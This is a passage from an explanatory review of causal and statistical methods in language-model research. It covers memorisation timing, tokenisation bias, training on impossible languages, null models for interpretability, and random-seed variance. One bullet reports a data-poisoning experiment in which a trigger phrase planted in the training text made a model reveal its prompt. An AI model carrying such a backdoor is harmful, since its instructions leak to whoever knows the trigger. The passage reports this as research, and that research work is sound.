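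The effects developed slowly. Scores started near 1, reached only about 3 at 10 million tokens, and passed 8 after about 50 million. Children have heard 10 million tokens by some point between the ages of two and five, but infants show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that children need biases specific to language.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. At the 10-million-token checkpoint, the model had processed each sentence only once, and a model trained repeatedly on the same 10 million tokens might have learned more. Children also have sights, sounds and other people to learn from. The scores are also hard to interpret. Desai and Nair did not subtract a control score, and the expected word after a gap was a punctuation mark, which they acknowledge as a possible confound.

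### Impossible languages

Researchers can also rewrite every sentence in the corpus. *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim by Chomsky and others that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. The researchers turned BabyLM into several impossible languages and trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each. Some languages shuffle the words of a sentence and others reverse them. In the "hop" languages, a marker showing whether the verb is singular or plural comes four words or four tokens after the verb, instead of directly after it.

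They measured learning by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In each group, the version closest to English had the lowest perplexity, but the differences were small for reversal and the hop languages.

Kallini and colleagues therefore examined the hop languages more closely and found that the marker had the lowest surprisal when it came directly after the verb. Interchange interventions showed that all the models carried the subject's number to the position just before the marker, but the model trained with the natural rule did this almost perfectly by step 1,500, earlier than the others. GPT-2 can thus learn a rule based on counting, but less efficiently than the natural rule. The researchers attribute this difference to a preference for patterns in which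 nearby words predict one another.

#### Objections

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the languages GPT-2 found hard are just more complex or random. This is a good objection to the language that shuffles each sentence at random, because even an ideal learner would predict it less well than English. The objection is weaker for the reversible languages. If English sentences and rewritten sentences correspond one to one, the rewriting leaves the entropy unchanged, and an ideal learner would predict both languages equally well. Any difference in how well a model predicts them then reflects the model's biases or limits.

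Tim Hunter objected in a 2025 article, cited in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), that Kallini and colleagues did not compare their impossible languages with ones based on phrases. The natural marker directly follows the verb, so its distance is also fixed, at zero. The experiment therefore shows a preference for short distances, not a preference for grammatical structure over counting.

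The results also depend on the language. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the method to other languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible ones. Models often learned the impossible variant more easily. *Anything Goes?* (2025) likewise found that learning did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. It is also unclear whether people would pass such a test. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. They prefer to ask what a model's pattern of successes and failures reveals about its biases.

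#### Larger models

In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage by which perplexity was higher on each impossible language than on its English control.

| Language | GPT-2, 114 million | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
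| New random order for each sentence | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| Fixed order for each sentence length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| Second part of the sentence reversed | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models master impossible languages as long as the rewriting preserves the meaning, which would mean that results from small GPT-2 models don't carry over to large ones. But the larger models also differ in their training. They had already learned English from enormous amounts of text, and the researchers only trained them further on the rewritten sentences. In every row, the smallest Qwen model also has smaller gaps than a Llama model six times its size. Prior training may therefore matter more than size. Testing this would require training large models from scratch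 on impossible languages.

### Many experiments in one training run

The main obstacle is the compute that training requires. Kallini and colleagues trained five models on each of 15 languages, and 75 training runs are practical only for small models. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, instead combined ten experiments in a single run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, following the recipe of the open model OLMo-2, and changed 1.8% of the text. For one experiment they added facts about invented people and things, and for another they added answers to test questions. Training once instead of ten times saves about nine tenths of the compute, apart from some short additional runs.

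This works only if the experiments don't affect one another. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the run includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if, for every set T of other experiments,

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

Checking every set of experiments for interference would take far more training than the method saves. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead took a partly trained model and briefly continued its training on text in which about 1% came from a single experiment. They did this for each experiment in turn, measuring the outcomes of all the experiments after each run, and then did one run with all the data together. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another, though the procedure did not suit one of the ten experiments. To confirm that the procedure could detect interference, they applied it to standard benchmarks.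 Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science test, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

The full run also reproduced the main results of five earlier studies:

- **Contaminated tests.** The model largely forgot test answers that it had seen four times, which raised its score by only about one point. Answers repeated 144 times raised it by 19.
- **Memorised strings.** Sequences containing rare tokens were the easiest to memorise.
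- **Poisoned text.** A trigger phrase planted in the training data made the model reveal its prompt.
- **Unseen passages.** The model completed 74.4% of a set of texts word for word, although it had never seen them in exactly that form.
- **Forgetting.** The model's predictions for a batch of text improved sharply just after training on it, then lost much of the gain.

On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the original OLMo-2 model. The short tests can't rule out interactions that build up over a whole run, but the successful replications make large ones unlikely.

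Grammar experiments are harder to combine. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise against sharing a training run between experiments that target similar behaviour or change much of the text. Misra and Mahowald's edits clearly illustrate the first problem, because removing "a few days" mattered much more when "a beautiful five days" was also missing. A researcher could probably remove one rare construction and add invented facts in the same run, but an impossible language needs its own run because it changes every sentence.

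## Estimating the effects of training choices from natural experiments

Even a shared training run costs more than most researchers can afford, and it reveals nothing about models that already exist. Developers usually train a large model once, on one dataset in one order, with one way of dividing text into tokens, so nobody observes how it would have turned out under other choices. In some respects, though, ordinary training resembles an experiment. Developers shuffle the text, so chance determines whether a given document comes early or late in training. They also limit the vocabulary to a round number of tokens, so some strings just miss getting a token of their own. Economists call such a situation a natural experiment, meaning that nobody set it up for research but it creates groups that researchers can fairly compare.

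### Potential outcomes during training

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses the random order of training text to study memorisation. It defines memorisation as the effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict that text. A text has many potential outcomes, because the model could have trained on it at any step or not at all, whereas each post in the online forum had only two, one for each icon.

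Let Y(c; g) be the log-likelihood that the model gives a text at checkpoint c if it trained on the text at step g, and let Y(c; never) be the log-likelihood if it never did. Then:

effect = Y(c; g) − Y(c; never)

For any text in the training data, the second term is counterfactual. Lesci and colleagues estimate the effect in three steps:

1. Choose the causal estimand. They took the average effect over a batch, the group of texts that the model processes in one training step, because estimating the effect for a single text takes much stronger assumptions.
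2. Find a statistical estimand, a quantity that contains only observable outcomes and equals the causal estimand if certain assumptions hold.
3. Choose an estimator, a formula for approximating the statistical estimand from a limited sample.

A larger sample reduces the error from the third step but does nothing about a false assumption in the second.

The simplest approach is to subtract the log-likelihood of held-out text, which the model never trains on, from that of the batch. This works if developers chose the held-out text at random. But they often remove duplicates only from the training text, so the two may differ for reasons unrelated to training.

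### Difference-in-differences

Lesci and colleagues therefore compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example, with the average log-likelihood per token in nats:

| Text | Before training on the batch | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the batch | −2.9 | −2.4 | 0.5 |
| Held out | −3.0 | −2.8 | 0.2 |

effect = (−2.4 − (−2.9)) − (−2.8 − (−3.0)) = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 nats

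The model improved by 0.2 nats on text it had not seen, so it would presumably have improved that much on the batch anyway. The remaining 0.3 nats make each token about 1.35 times as probable. Comparing only the two values after training would give 0.4 nats, because the batch was slightly easier to predict from the start.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the batch, the batch's average log-likelihood would have changed as much as that of the held-out text. Researchers cannot check this directly because the model did train on the batch, but random shuffling makes it plausible. The calculation also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it takes place. Repeated texts are a problem for the method because a model may still be forgetting one copy when it trains on the next.

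Subtracting the earlier value usually also makes the estimate more precise, because a text that is hard to predict before training tends to stay hard afterwards. If ρ is the correlation between a text's log-likelihoods at the two times, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the simple comparison, so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to a fifth.

Researchers can also estimate the missing outcome by training many models with and without a text, but the result is an average over training runs, so it describes a type of model rather than any particular one. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that studies tracing behaviour to training data often confuse the effect on a type of model with the effect on a particular model. Influence functions avoid retraining but rely on mathematical conditions that language models rarely meet.

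A third method counts a text as memorised if the model can complete it word for word. This assumes that the model could not have done so without training on the text, which is reasonable for a long, unusual text but not for a predictable one. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model, for instance, completed many passages that it had never seen in exactly that form.

### What the Pythia models remember

Lesci and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on deduplicated text. They studied only the first pass through that text, which took 95,000 steps. Pythia's developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so Lesci and colleagues treated the 1,000 batches between two checkpoints as one group. They sampled 100 sequences of about 2,000 tokens from each group and compared them with 2,000 held-out sequences. The first measurement can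 come almost 1,000 steps after the model was trained on a sequence, so even the "instantaneous" effect includes some forgetting.

Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. The smallest model showed no lasting effect. In the others, the average effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the text.

The immediate effect was strongest early in training and roughly followed the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Pythia's developers lowered this rate over the course of training. But by the end of the first pass, much of the early text's effect had faded, and the last groups had the strongest remaining effect. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates make a model learn new text strongly but also overwrite what it learned before, while the small updates near the end leave earlier learning mostly intact.

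This explanation is plausible, but the Pythia runs cannot test it. The learning rate fell during training, so the models saw later text when updates were smaller. Separating the effect of timing from that of the learning rate would require runs with different learning-rate schedules. The lack of variation between runs also limits the finding that the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model is predictable from the 410-million-parameter model. All the models saw the same text in the same order with the same type of schedule, so the similarity may not extend to models trained differently.

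#### Does the order of training text matter?

Pythia's developers had expected models to memorise later text better, but their 2023 experiments found no effect of order. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in measurement and statistics. This explanation is credible because most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared when they measured the share of tokens predicted correctly instead of the log-likelihood. Biderman, who led the Pythia project, and colleagues now accept that order matters.

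Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, which tests whether someone secretly built a model from another developer's. They correlated the suspect model's log-likelihood on each original training text with that text's position in the training order. If the developer shuffled the texts at random and the suspect model is unrelated, only chance can produce a correlation, so the p-value is exact whatever the texts contain.

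In tests on more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1 for models tested on their own training text. Order therefore has a real but small effect, which takes a large sample to detect.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested by experiment how the timing of training text affects memorization in *Hubble*. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text at random, repeating some of them up to 256 times. Six models with one billion parameters received the insertions during only part of their training. The model that received them in the first quarter no longer had them memorized at the end, while the one that received them in the last quarter had memorized more than a model that received them throughout.

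This strongly supports the recency effect in the Pythia models, because here the researchers chose the timing themselves. Both teams conclude that developers should place sensitive text early in training. The match is not exact, since the Pythia study measured the effect of seeing a text once. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a kind of experiment that takes less compute, in which researchers edit a single stretch of the training text and retrain from the checkpoint just before it.

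### Strings that just miss the vocabulary

The choice of tokens is harder to study, because it affects the whole training run. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, it always reaches the model as one token, but otherwise it might be split into "he" and "llo". *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a string's probability depends on whether it has its own token.

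Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to strings with and without their own token doesn't isolate the effect of having a token. Strings with their own token are more common, so a difference in probability could reflect frequency. Splitting "hello" by hand in a finished model doesn't isolate the effect either, because the model was never trained on it split that way.

The solution comes from how tokenisers build their vocabularies. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, starts with single characters and finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text. It merges the pair into a new token, then repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance, such as 32,000. The order of the merges ranks the tokens. The strings ranked 31,999 and 32,001 are almost equally common, but only the first gets its own token.

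Regression discontinuity, a method from educational research in 1960, is designed for such cutoffs. Suppose a scholarship goes to every student who scores at least 80 in an exam. Students who score 79 and 80 are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their later results is probably due to the scholarship. In the tokeniser, the rank corresponds to the exam score. The method assumes that without the cutoff, the average outcome would change smoothly with rank.

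Few strings lie exactly at the cutoff, so Lesci and colleagues used a window of 5,000 around it and fitted a regression:

Y = α + β × (rank / 1,000) + ψ × W + error

Y is the string's log probability, averaged over the contexts where it occurs. If a string doesn't have its own token, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. W is 1 if the string has its own token and 0 otherwise. The slope β captures the gradual change in Y with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff, which is the effect to be estimated.

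#### Why a perfect model would show no effect

A perfect model gives every string its true probability in the language, however the tokeniser divides it, so ψ is zero. If "hello" has a true probability of 1/1,000 in some context, the model assigns it 1/1,000 when it is a single token. When it is two tokens, the model might assign 1/50 to "he" and 1/20 to "llo" after "he", and the product is again 1/1,000.

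At the other extreme, an untrained model that gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability gives a string with its own token a probability of 1/32,000 and a string made of two tokens a probability of 1/32,000². The log probabilities differ by ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats. Any effect in a trained model therefore shows how far the model is from treating the two ways of dividing a string into tokens alike.

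#### How large the effect is

Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models because the developers of Pythia and OLMo do not publish the ranking of tokens beyond the cutoff. They built a list of 320,000 tokens, cut it at different sizes, and trained models similar to Llama on a six-gigabyte collection of English text.

In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, strings just inside the cutoff had an average log probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for strings just outside. Having its own token therefore raises a string's log probability by 2.88 nats, making it more than 17 times as probable. The effect was 2.51 nats with WordPiece, which chooses merges by how strongly two tokens are associated rather than by how often they occur together. In models with 340 million and 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7, so it was smaller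 than in the 57-million-parameter model but showed no clear sign of continuing to shrink with size.

In the smallest model, the effect fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of training and then slowly grew again, even though the model was getting better at predicting text. This was surprising, because one might expect a better model to be closer to a perfect one in this respect too.

The estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side of the cutoff. Allowing the trend to curve gave similar but noisier results. Lesci and colleagues also excluded tokens that form part of longer ones in the vocabulary. Adding "hello" to the vocabulary changes how often "he" appears as a separate token, so the two are not independent cases.

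These results also matter for studies that use surprisal, because part of a model's surprisal at a rare word may reflect the tokeniser rather than anything a reader would find unexpected. An effect of 2.88 nats is about 4.2 bits, roughly the size of a typical filler-gap interaction in simple sentences. Studies that use minimal pairs avoid this problem if they measure the same word in both conditions. Studies of reading times, however, compare different words, and a regression that includes only word length and frequency would not remove a jump in surprisal between two almost equally frequent words.

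#### Common words

The jump at the cutoff is a local effect that applies to strings ranked near 32,000, not to a word such as "the". Any realistic vocabulary includes "the", and no comparable string lacks its own token, so the data contain no direct evidence of how a model would treat "the" if it always saw it split into two tokens.

Lesci and colleagues think their result may extend beyond the window, because the probabilities changed little with rank inside it. But the effect was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the strings near the cutoff are more common. They suggest this is because models get more training in predicting the parts of common strings. If so, splitting "the" might matter much less than the estimate at 32,000 implies. The effects for vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 were similar, which is some evidence that the result does extend to rarer strings.

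All the models were trained on English. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the same bias could make models less likely to generate languages in which tokenisers split words into more pieces, but testing that would require multilingual models.

### The case for using these methods in model development

Companies that build language models keep large records of past decisions and their results. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, argue that developers make too little use of causal methods to learn from such records. One of their examples is a router, a program that sends each user's query to one of several models. If it sends harder queries to the larger model, a simple comparison of success rates can make that model look worse than it is. Here is a version with invented numbers:

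| Model | Success on hard queries | Success on easy queries | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60% of 80 queries | 95% of 20 queries | 67% |
| Small | 40% of 20 queries | 90% of 80 queries | 80% |

The large model does better on both types of query but worse overall. To correct for this, an analyst calculates how each model would have done on all the queries:

expected success of a model = Σ P(type of query) × its success rate on that type

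Half of the 200 queries are hard, so the estimates are 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 95 = 77.5% for the large model and 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 90 = 65% for the small one.

The correction works only if the records include every confounder. Frauen and colleagues say it is an open question whether the query text and the rest of the log include them all. Each model must also have received some queries of each type. If the router had sent every hard query to the large model, the records would contain no evidence of how the small one handles them.

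Another example is using a language model to grade other models' answers. Suppose this judge scores long answers too highly. Grading more answers makes its average score more precise but doesn't remove the bias, and the true quality isn't identifiable without human ratings. A small random sample of human ratings can correct the bias. If the judge's average score is 7.8 on 100,000 answers, and people rate a random 500 of them 0.9 points lower on average than the judge does, the corrected estimate is 7.8 − 0.9 = 6.9.

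Frauen and colleagues mostly propose uses without testing them, though they cite a study in which correcting for past assignments improved routing. Their claim that developers underuse these methods is hard to verify, because companies publish little about how they make such decisions. A company that controls its own router can more simply send a small share of queries to a model chosen at random, which requires no assumption about what the records contain.

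The methods should be most useful where experiments are expensive, as in choosing the mixture of books, code and web pages for training. Frauen and colleagues suggest using the proportions as the treatment and learning to predict a model's performance from them. This is difficult because a company completes few large training runs, and two runs usually differ in more than their data. The shuffle and the vocabulary cutoff cannot help, because they create comparison groups within a single run, and the overall mixture, like the size of the model, is normally the same for every text in a run.

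### The records that outsiders need

| Question | Records needed | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| How long does a model remember a text? | The exact training order, checkpoints from before and after, and text that the developers held out | Public for Pythia |
| Does a string's own token raise its probability? | The ranking of tokens on both sides of the cutoff, and the model's token probabilities | Not public for Pythia or OLMo, but Lesci and colleagues released theirs |
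| Which model handles a query better? | The query, the model chosen, the result, and whatever else influenced the choice | Usually only in company logs |

Even the best public training records have gaps. Pythia has no official held-out set, so Lesci and colleagues had to ask its developers, who confirmed that they had not trained on the validation part of the original dataset. The researchers also left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the published training order.

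Kuditipudi and colleagues later found a likely reason. In the version of that model labelled as deduplicated, memorization of text tracked the order of the original, non-deduplicated dataset (p = 10⁻⁶⁰), so its developers had apparently trained it on the wrong data. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the mistake without knowing the exact order of both datasets. An analysis that relied on the label would have assigned texts to the wrong training steps.

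Developers who can't release all their training text, for legal or commercial reasons, could still publish some information about it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing the relative order of the Wikipedia articles in the training text, which would be enough for outsiders to run their test. Estimating how quickly a model forgets would also require the checkpoints.

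## Null models, random seeds and competing explanations

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to depend on the photographs. The researchers used this result to show the danger of running many tests. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes. If each has a one in a thousand chance of a false positive, about 130 will seem active by luck. A correction for multiple comparisons requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, no active regions remained when the researchers reanalysed the scan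 with such a correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately makes the same kind of error with a BERT model whose weights are random. It uses 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For each layer, the analysis averages the token vectors in each sentence, finds the main directions in which these averages vary, and correlates the sentences' positions along each direction with their labels. Although the model was never trained, several correlations have p-values below 0.05, and a probe predicts the labels better than chance.

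If 600 combinations of layer and direction were tested, about 30 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05/600 ≈ 0.00008. Correlations this weak would not meet that threshold.

A probe can predict sentiment from the activations of an untrained network. The network still gives each word its own vector, so the probe can memorise that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network learned to represent sentiment, and more data would only make the accuracy estimate more certain.

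### Comparing with networks that lack the mechanism

The remedy is to compare the trained network with null models, networks that can't contain the mechanism in question. Control tasks randomise the labels, whereas most null models randomise some part of the network. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the score that is supposed to support the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
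2. Build B null models.
3. Run the whole analysis on each one, including the training of a new probe.
4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate the p-value.
5. Report how far the trained network's score lies above the null models' average, relative to the spread of their scores.

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

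With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual threshold. The choice of null model determines what the test can show:

| Null model | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Whether training contributed to the result |
| Trained word vectors with random layers above them | Whether the trained layers add to what the word vectors contain |
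| One layer reinitialised | Whether the result depends on what that layer learned |
| An early checkpoint | Whether the result depends on later training |
| Activations rotated at random | Whether the result depends on individual neurons |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. On 1,000 review sentences, every layer of a trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its later layers beat the random networks by more than its earlier layers did, and individual words predict a review's sentiment so well that a trained network has little room to do better.

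For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common tag. The third task used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the last layers, the difference was about 25 times the spread of the null scores. The model learns something about geography beyond its word vectors, but much of the probe's success comes from those vectors.

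#### Features in random networks

Null models also expose a weakness in a common method for scoring sparse autoencoders, the tool Hanna and Mueller used to split activations into features. In this method, a language model reads passages where a feature is active and describes what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict whether marked tokens in other passages activate the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared these scores for trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

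The scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model but were easier to tell apart in small models. Scores fell almost to chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. A feature can therefore score well just by responding consistently to a particular word. The features of randomised models did tend to respond to one or a few tokens, while those of trained models responded to a wider range in later layers.

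A good description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that training produced it. Hanna and Mueller's labels have better support, because changing the labelled features changed the model's prediction in the expected direction.

### How much depends on the random seed

Two networks with the same design and training data may also differ after training, because the random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, giving ten runs per size including the originals.

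Runs of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often chose different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around training step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If two runs would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. So two runs with the same accuracy can give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

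Probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and grammatical links, gave similar scores across seeds. Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in the training loss. Both were among the ten runs with 410 million parameters, so a researcher who picked one run of that size at random would have had a one in five chance of studying an outlier.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probabilities of five runs per size, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between runs. They found four phases:

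- **Up to about step 16.** All runs give every token nearly the same probability.
- **Steps 16 to 256.** The runs become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
- **Steps 256 to 2,000.** The runs move apart as they start to use context.
- **After step 2,000.** The larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest end training about as far apart as they began.

The models' predictions improved throughout, even while the runs' predictions were becoming less similar. Two models that use only word frequencies make the same poor predictions. Once they use context, both improve but make different mistakes. Results on BLiMP's minimal pairs showed broadly the same phases.

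At the end of training, the runs agreed more on function words such as "the" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were further apart than at the start. The five runs with 410 million parameters include one of the two outliers, so normal runs of that size may agree more closely than the results suggest.

These differences limit what we can conclude from a single run. The three attention heads that Kumon and Yanaka found in a Pythia model would probably be in different positions if the model were trained with another seed, because nothing assigns a role to a particular head. Their more general claim, that filler-gap constructions share components, is better supported because they tested several models. A difference of a few points in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments on training text could also come from the seed.

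### Several explanations for one network

More seeds and more data reduce random error, but they don't help researchers choose between explanations that would fit equally well even with unlimited data. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes the chosen tests. Researchers may treat some candidates as equivalent, for example if they differ only in which value is called 0 and which 1.

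Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or, which can be done in more than one way. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or that either the first is true and the second false or the second is true and the first false.

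The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed. They found 85, and on average each had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for their variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

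When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping.

These counts can't be applied to language models. Exclusive-or has only four combinations of inputs, which places few constraints on an explanation. Training one network on several logical functions, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, so richer behaviour may rule out more of them. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits, so the problem isn't limited to exclusive-or.

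#### Underspecification

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes of the problem. One is underspecification, which means that the data fit many explanations. It mainly affects methods that predict something from activations. Suppose every honest statement in a dataset is also formal, and every dishonest one informal. A probe could reach the same accuracy by detecting honesty, formality or any mixture of the two.

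The paper's main remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting the probe's complexity. This rules out a probe that memorises each statement, but it may not distinguish honesty from formality, because both could be simple directions. Joshi and colleagues recommend data in which the two properties vary separately. This works better here, because an honest but informal statement would show which property the probe detects.

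#### Overdetermination

Overdetermination means that several pathways inside the network are each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods. In one real model, for example, backup heads take over when researchers disable a name mover head. In the paper's minimal example, two components A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1.

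If a network contains two components, A and B, that play identical roles, a circuit with either one alone may always give the right output. A preference for small circuits then rules out the circuit with both, although that circuit correctly describes the network. The preference also gives no reason to choose A over B.

The remedy is to ask for more than the normal output. The table shows what happens when X is 0 and a researcher sets one component to 1:

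| | Output after setting A to 1 | Output after setting B to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components predicts both results. In a large network, pathways may be active only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate them.

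### What each method licenses

Some disputes arise because researchers answer one causal question and describe the result as an answer to another. Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's three levels of causal question to match claims with evidence. The table applies their scheme to "the keys to the cabinet are".

| Level | Question | Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
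| Association | Do the activations at "cabinet" predict the subject's number? | Probing | The number is decodable there | Whether the network uses it |
| Intervention | Does replacing those activations change the verb? | Activation patching | The replacement affects the verb in the sentences tested | Whether other components could do the same |
| Intervention | Does disabling a set of components change the verb? | Circuit discovery | This set matters in the sentences tested | Whether it is the only such set |
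| Counterfactual | Would the model have written "is" in this very sentence if it had represented the subject as singular? | None of these alone | | |

A counterfactual concerns a particular case. Pearl's method for answering it has three steps: use the observed case to infer what else influenced the outcome, change one variable, and work out the result with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching carries out only the second step, so it can't answer counterfactual questions by itself.

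Joshi and colleagues' objection seems too strict for questions about a single activation. An ordinary run of a language model has no hidden influences on its probabilities, so rerunning the same sentence with one activation replaced shows exactly what probabilities the model would have produced with that replacement. The objection is stronger for a concept such as "singular", which has no single vector to insert.

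In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Between 47% and 54% of the claims used wording that could imply a higher level than the method supports, depending on how strictly the study treated conventional phrases. Typical examples were "encodes" for the result of a probe and "the circuit" for one of possibly many circuits. These percentages are rough because language models classified the claims, and seven of them agreed only moderately on the size of the gap (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). Many researchers also use "encodes" to mean only "allows a probe to predict". The study measures how readers could misunderstand the papers, so its results don't suggest that the experiments are unreliable.

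### Is a useful explanation enough?

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one, as long as it helps people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues point to a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks and now measures progress on proxy tasks, testable stand-ins for the problems it wants to solve. Nanda also advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting or probing, and to add complexity only when those fail. This protects against some of the same errors as a null model, because researchers don't credit an elaborate explanation with what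 a simple method could do.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to other situations. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. The example with A and B shows why usefulness can't fully replace identifiability. The two one-component circuits predict the network's normal output equally well, but both mislead someone who wants to stop the network from producing a 1, because disabling either component alone has no effect. Judging explanations by their usefulness still requires saying which uses count, and some uses require evidence that rules out the alternatives.

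### Statistical guarantees for interventions

A reported effect should come with a measure of uncertainty. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the result.

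The researcher first states the estimand, the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated range of inputs X and interventions I:

θ = E[score(X, I)]

The simplest version then puts the following margin on either side of the observed average after n tests:

margin = √( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

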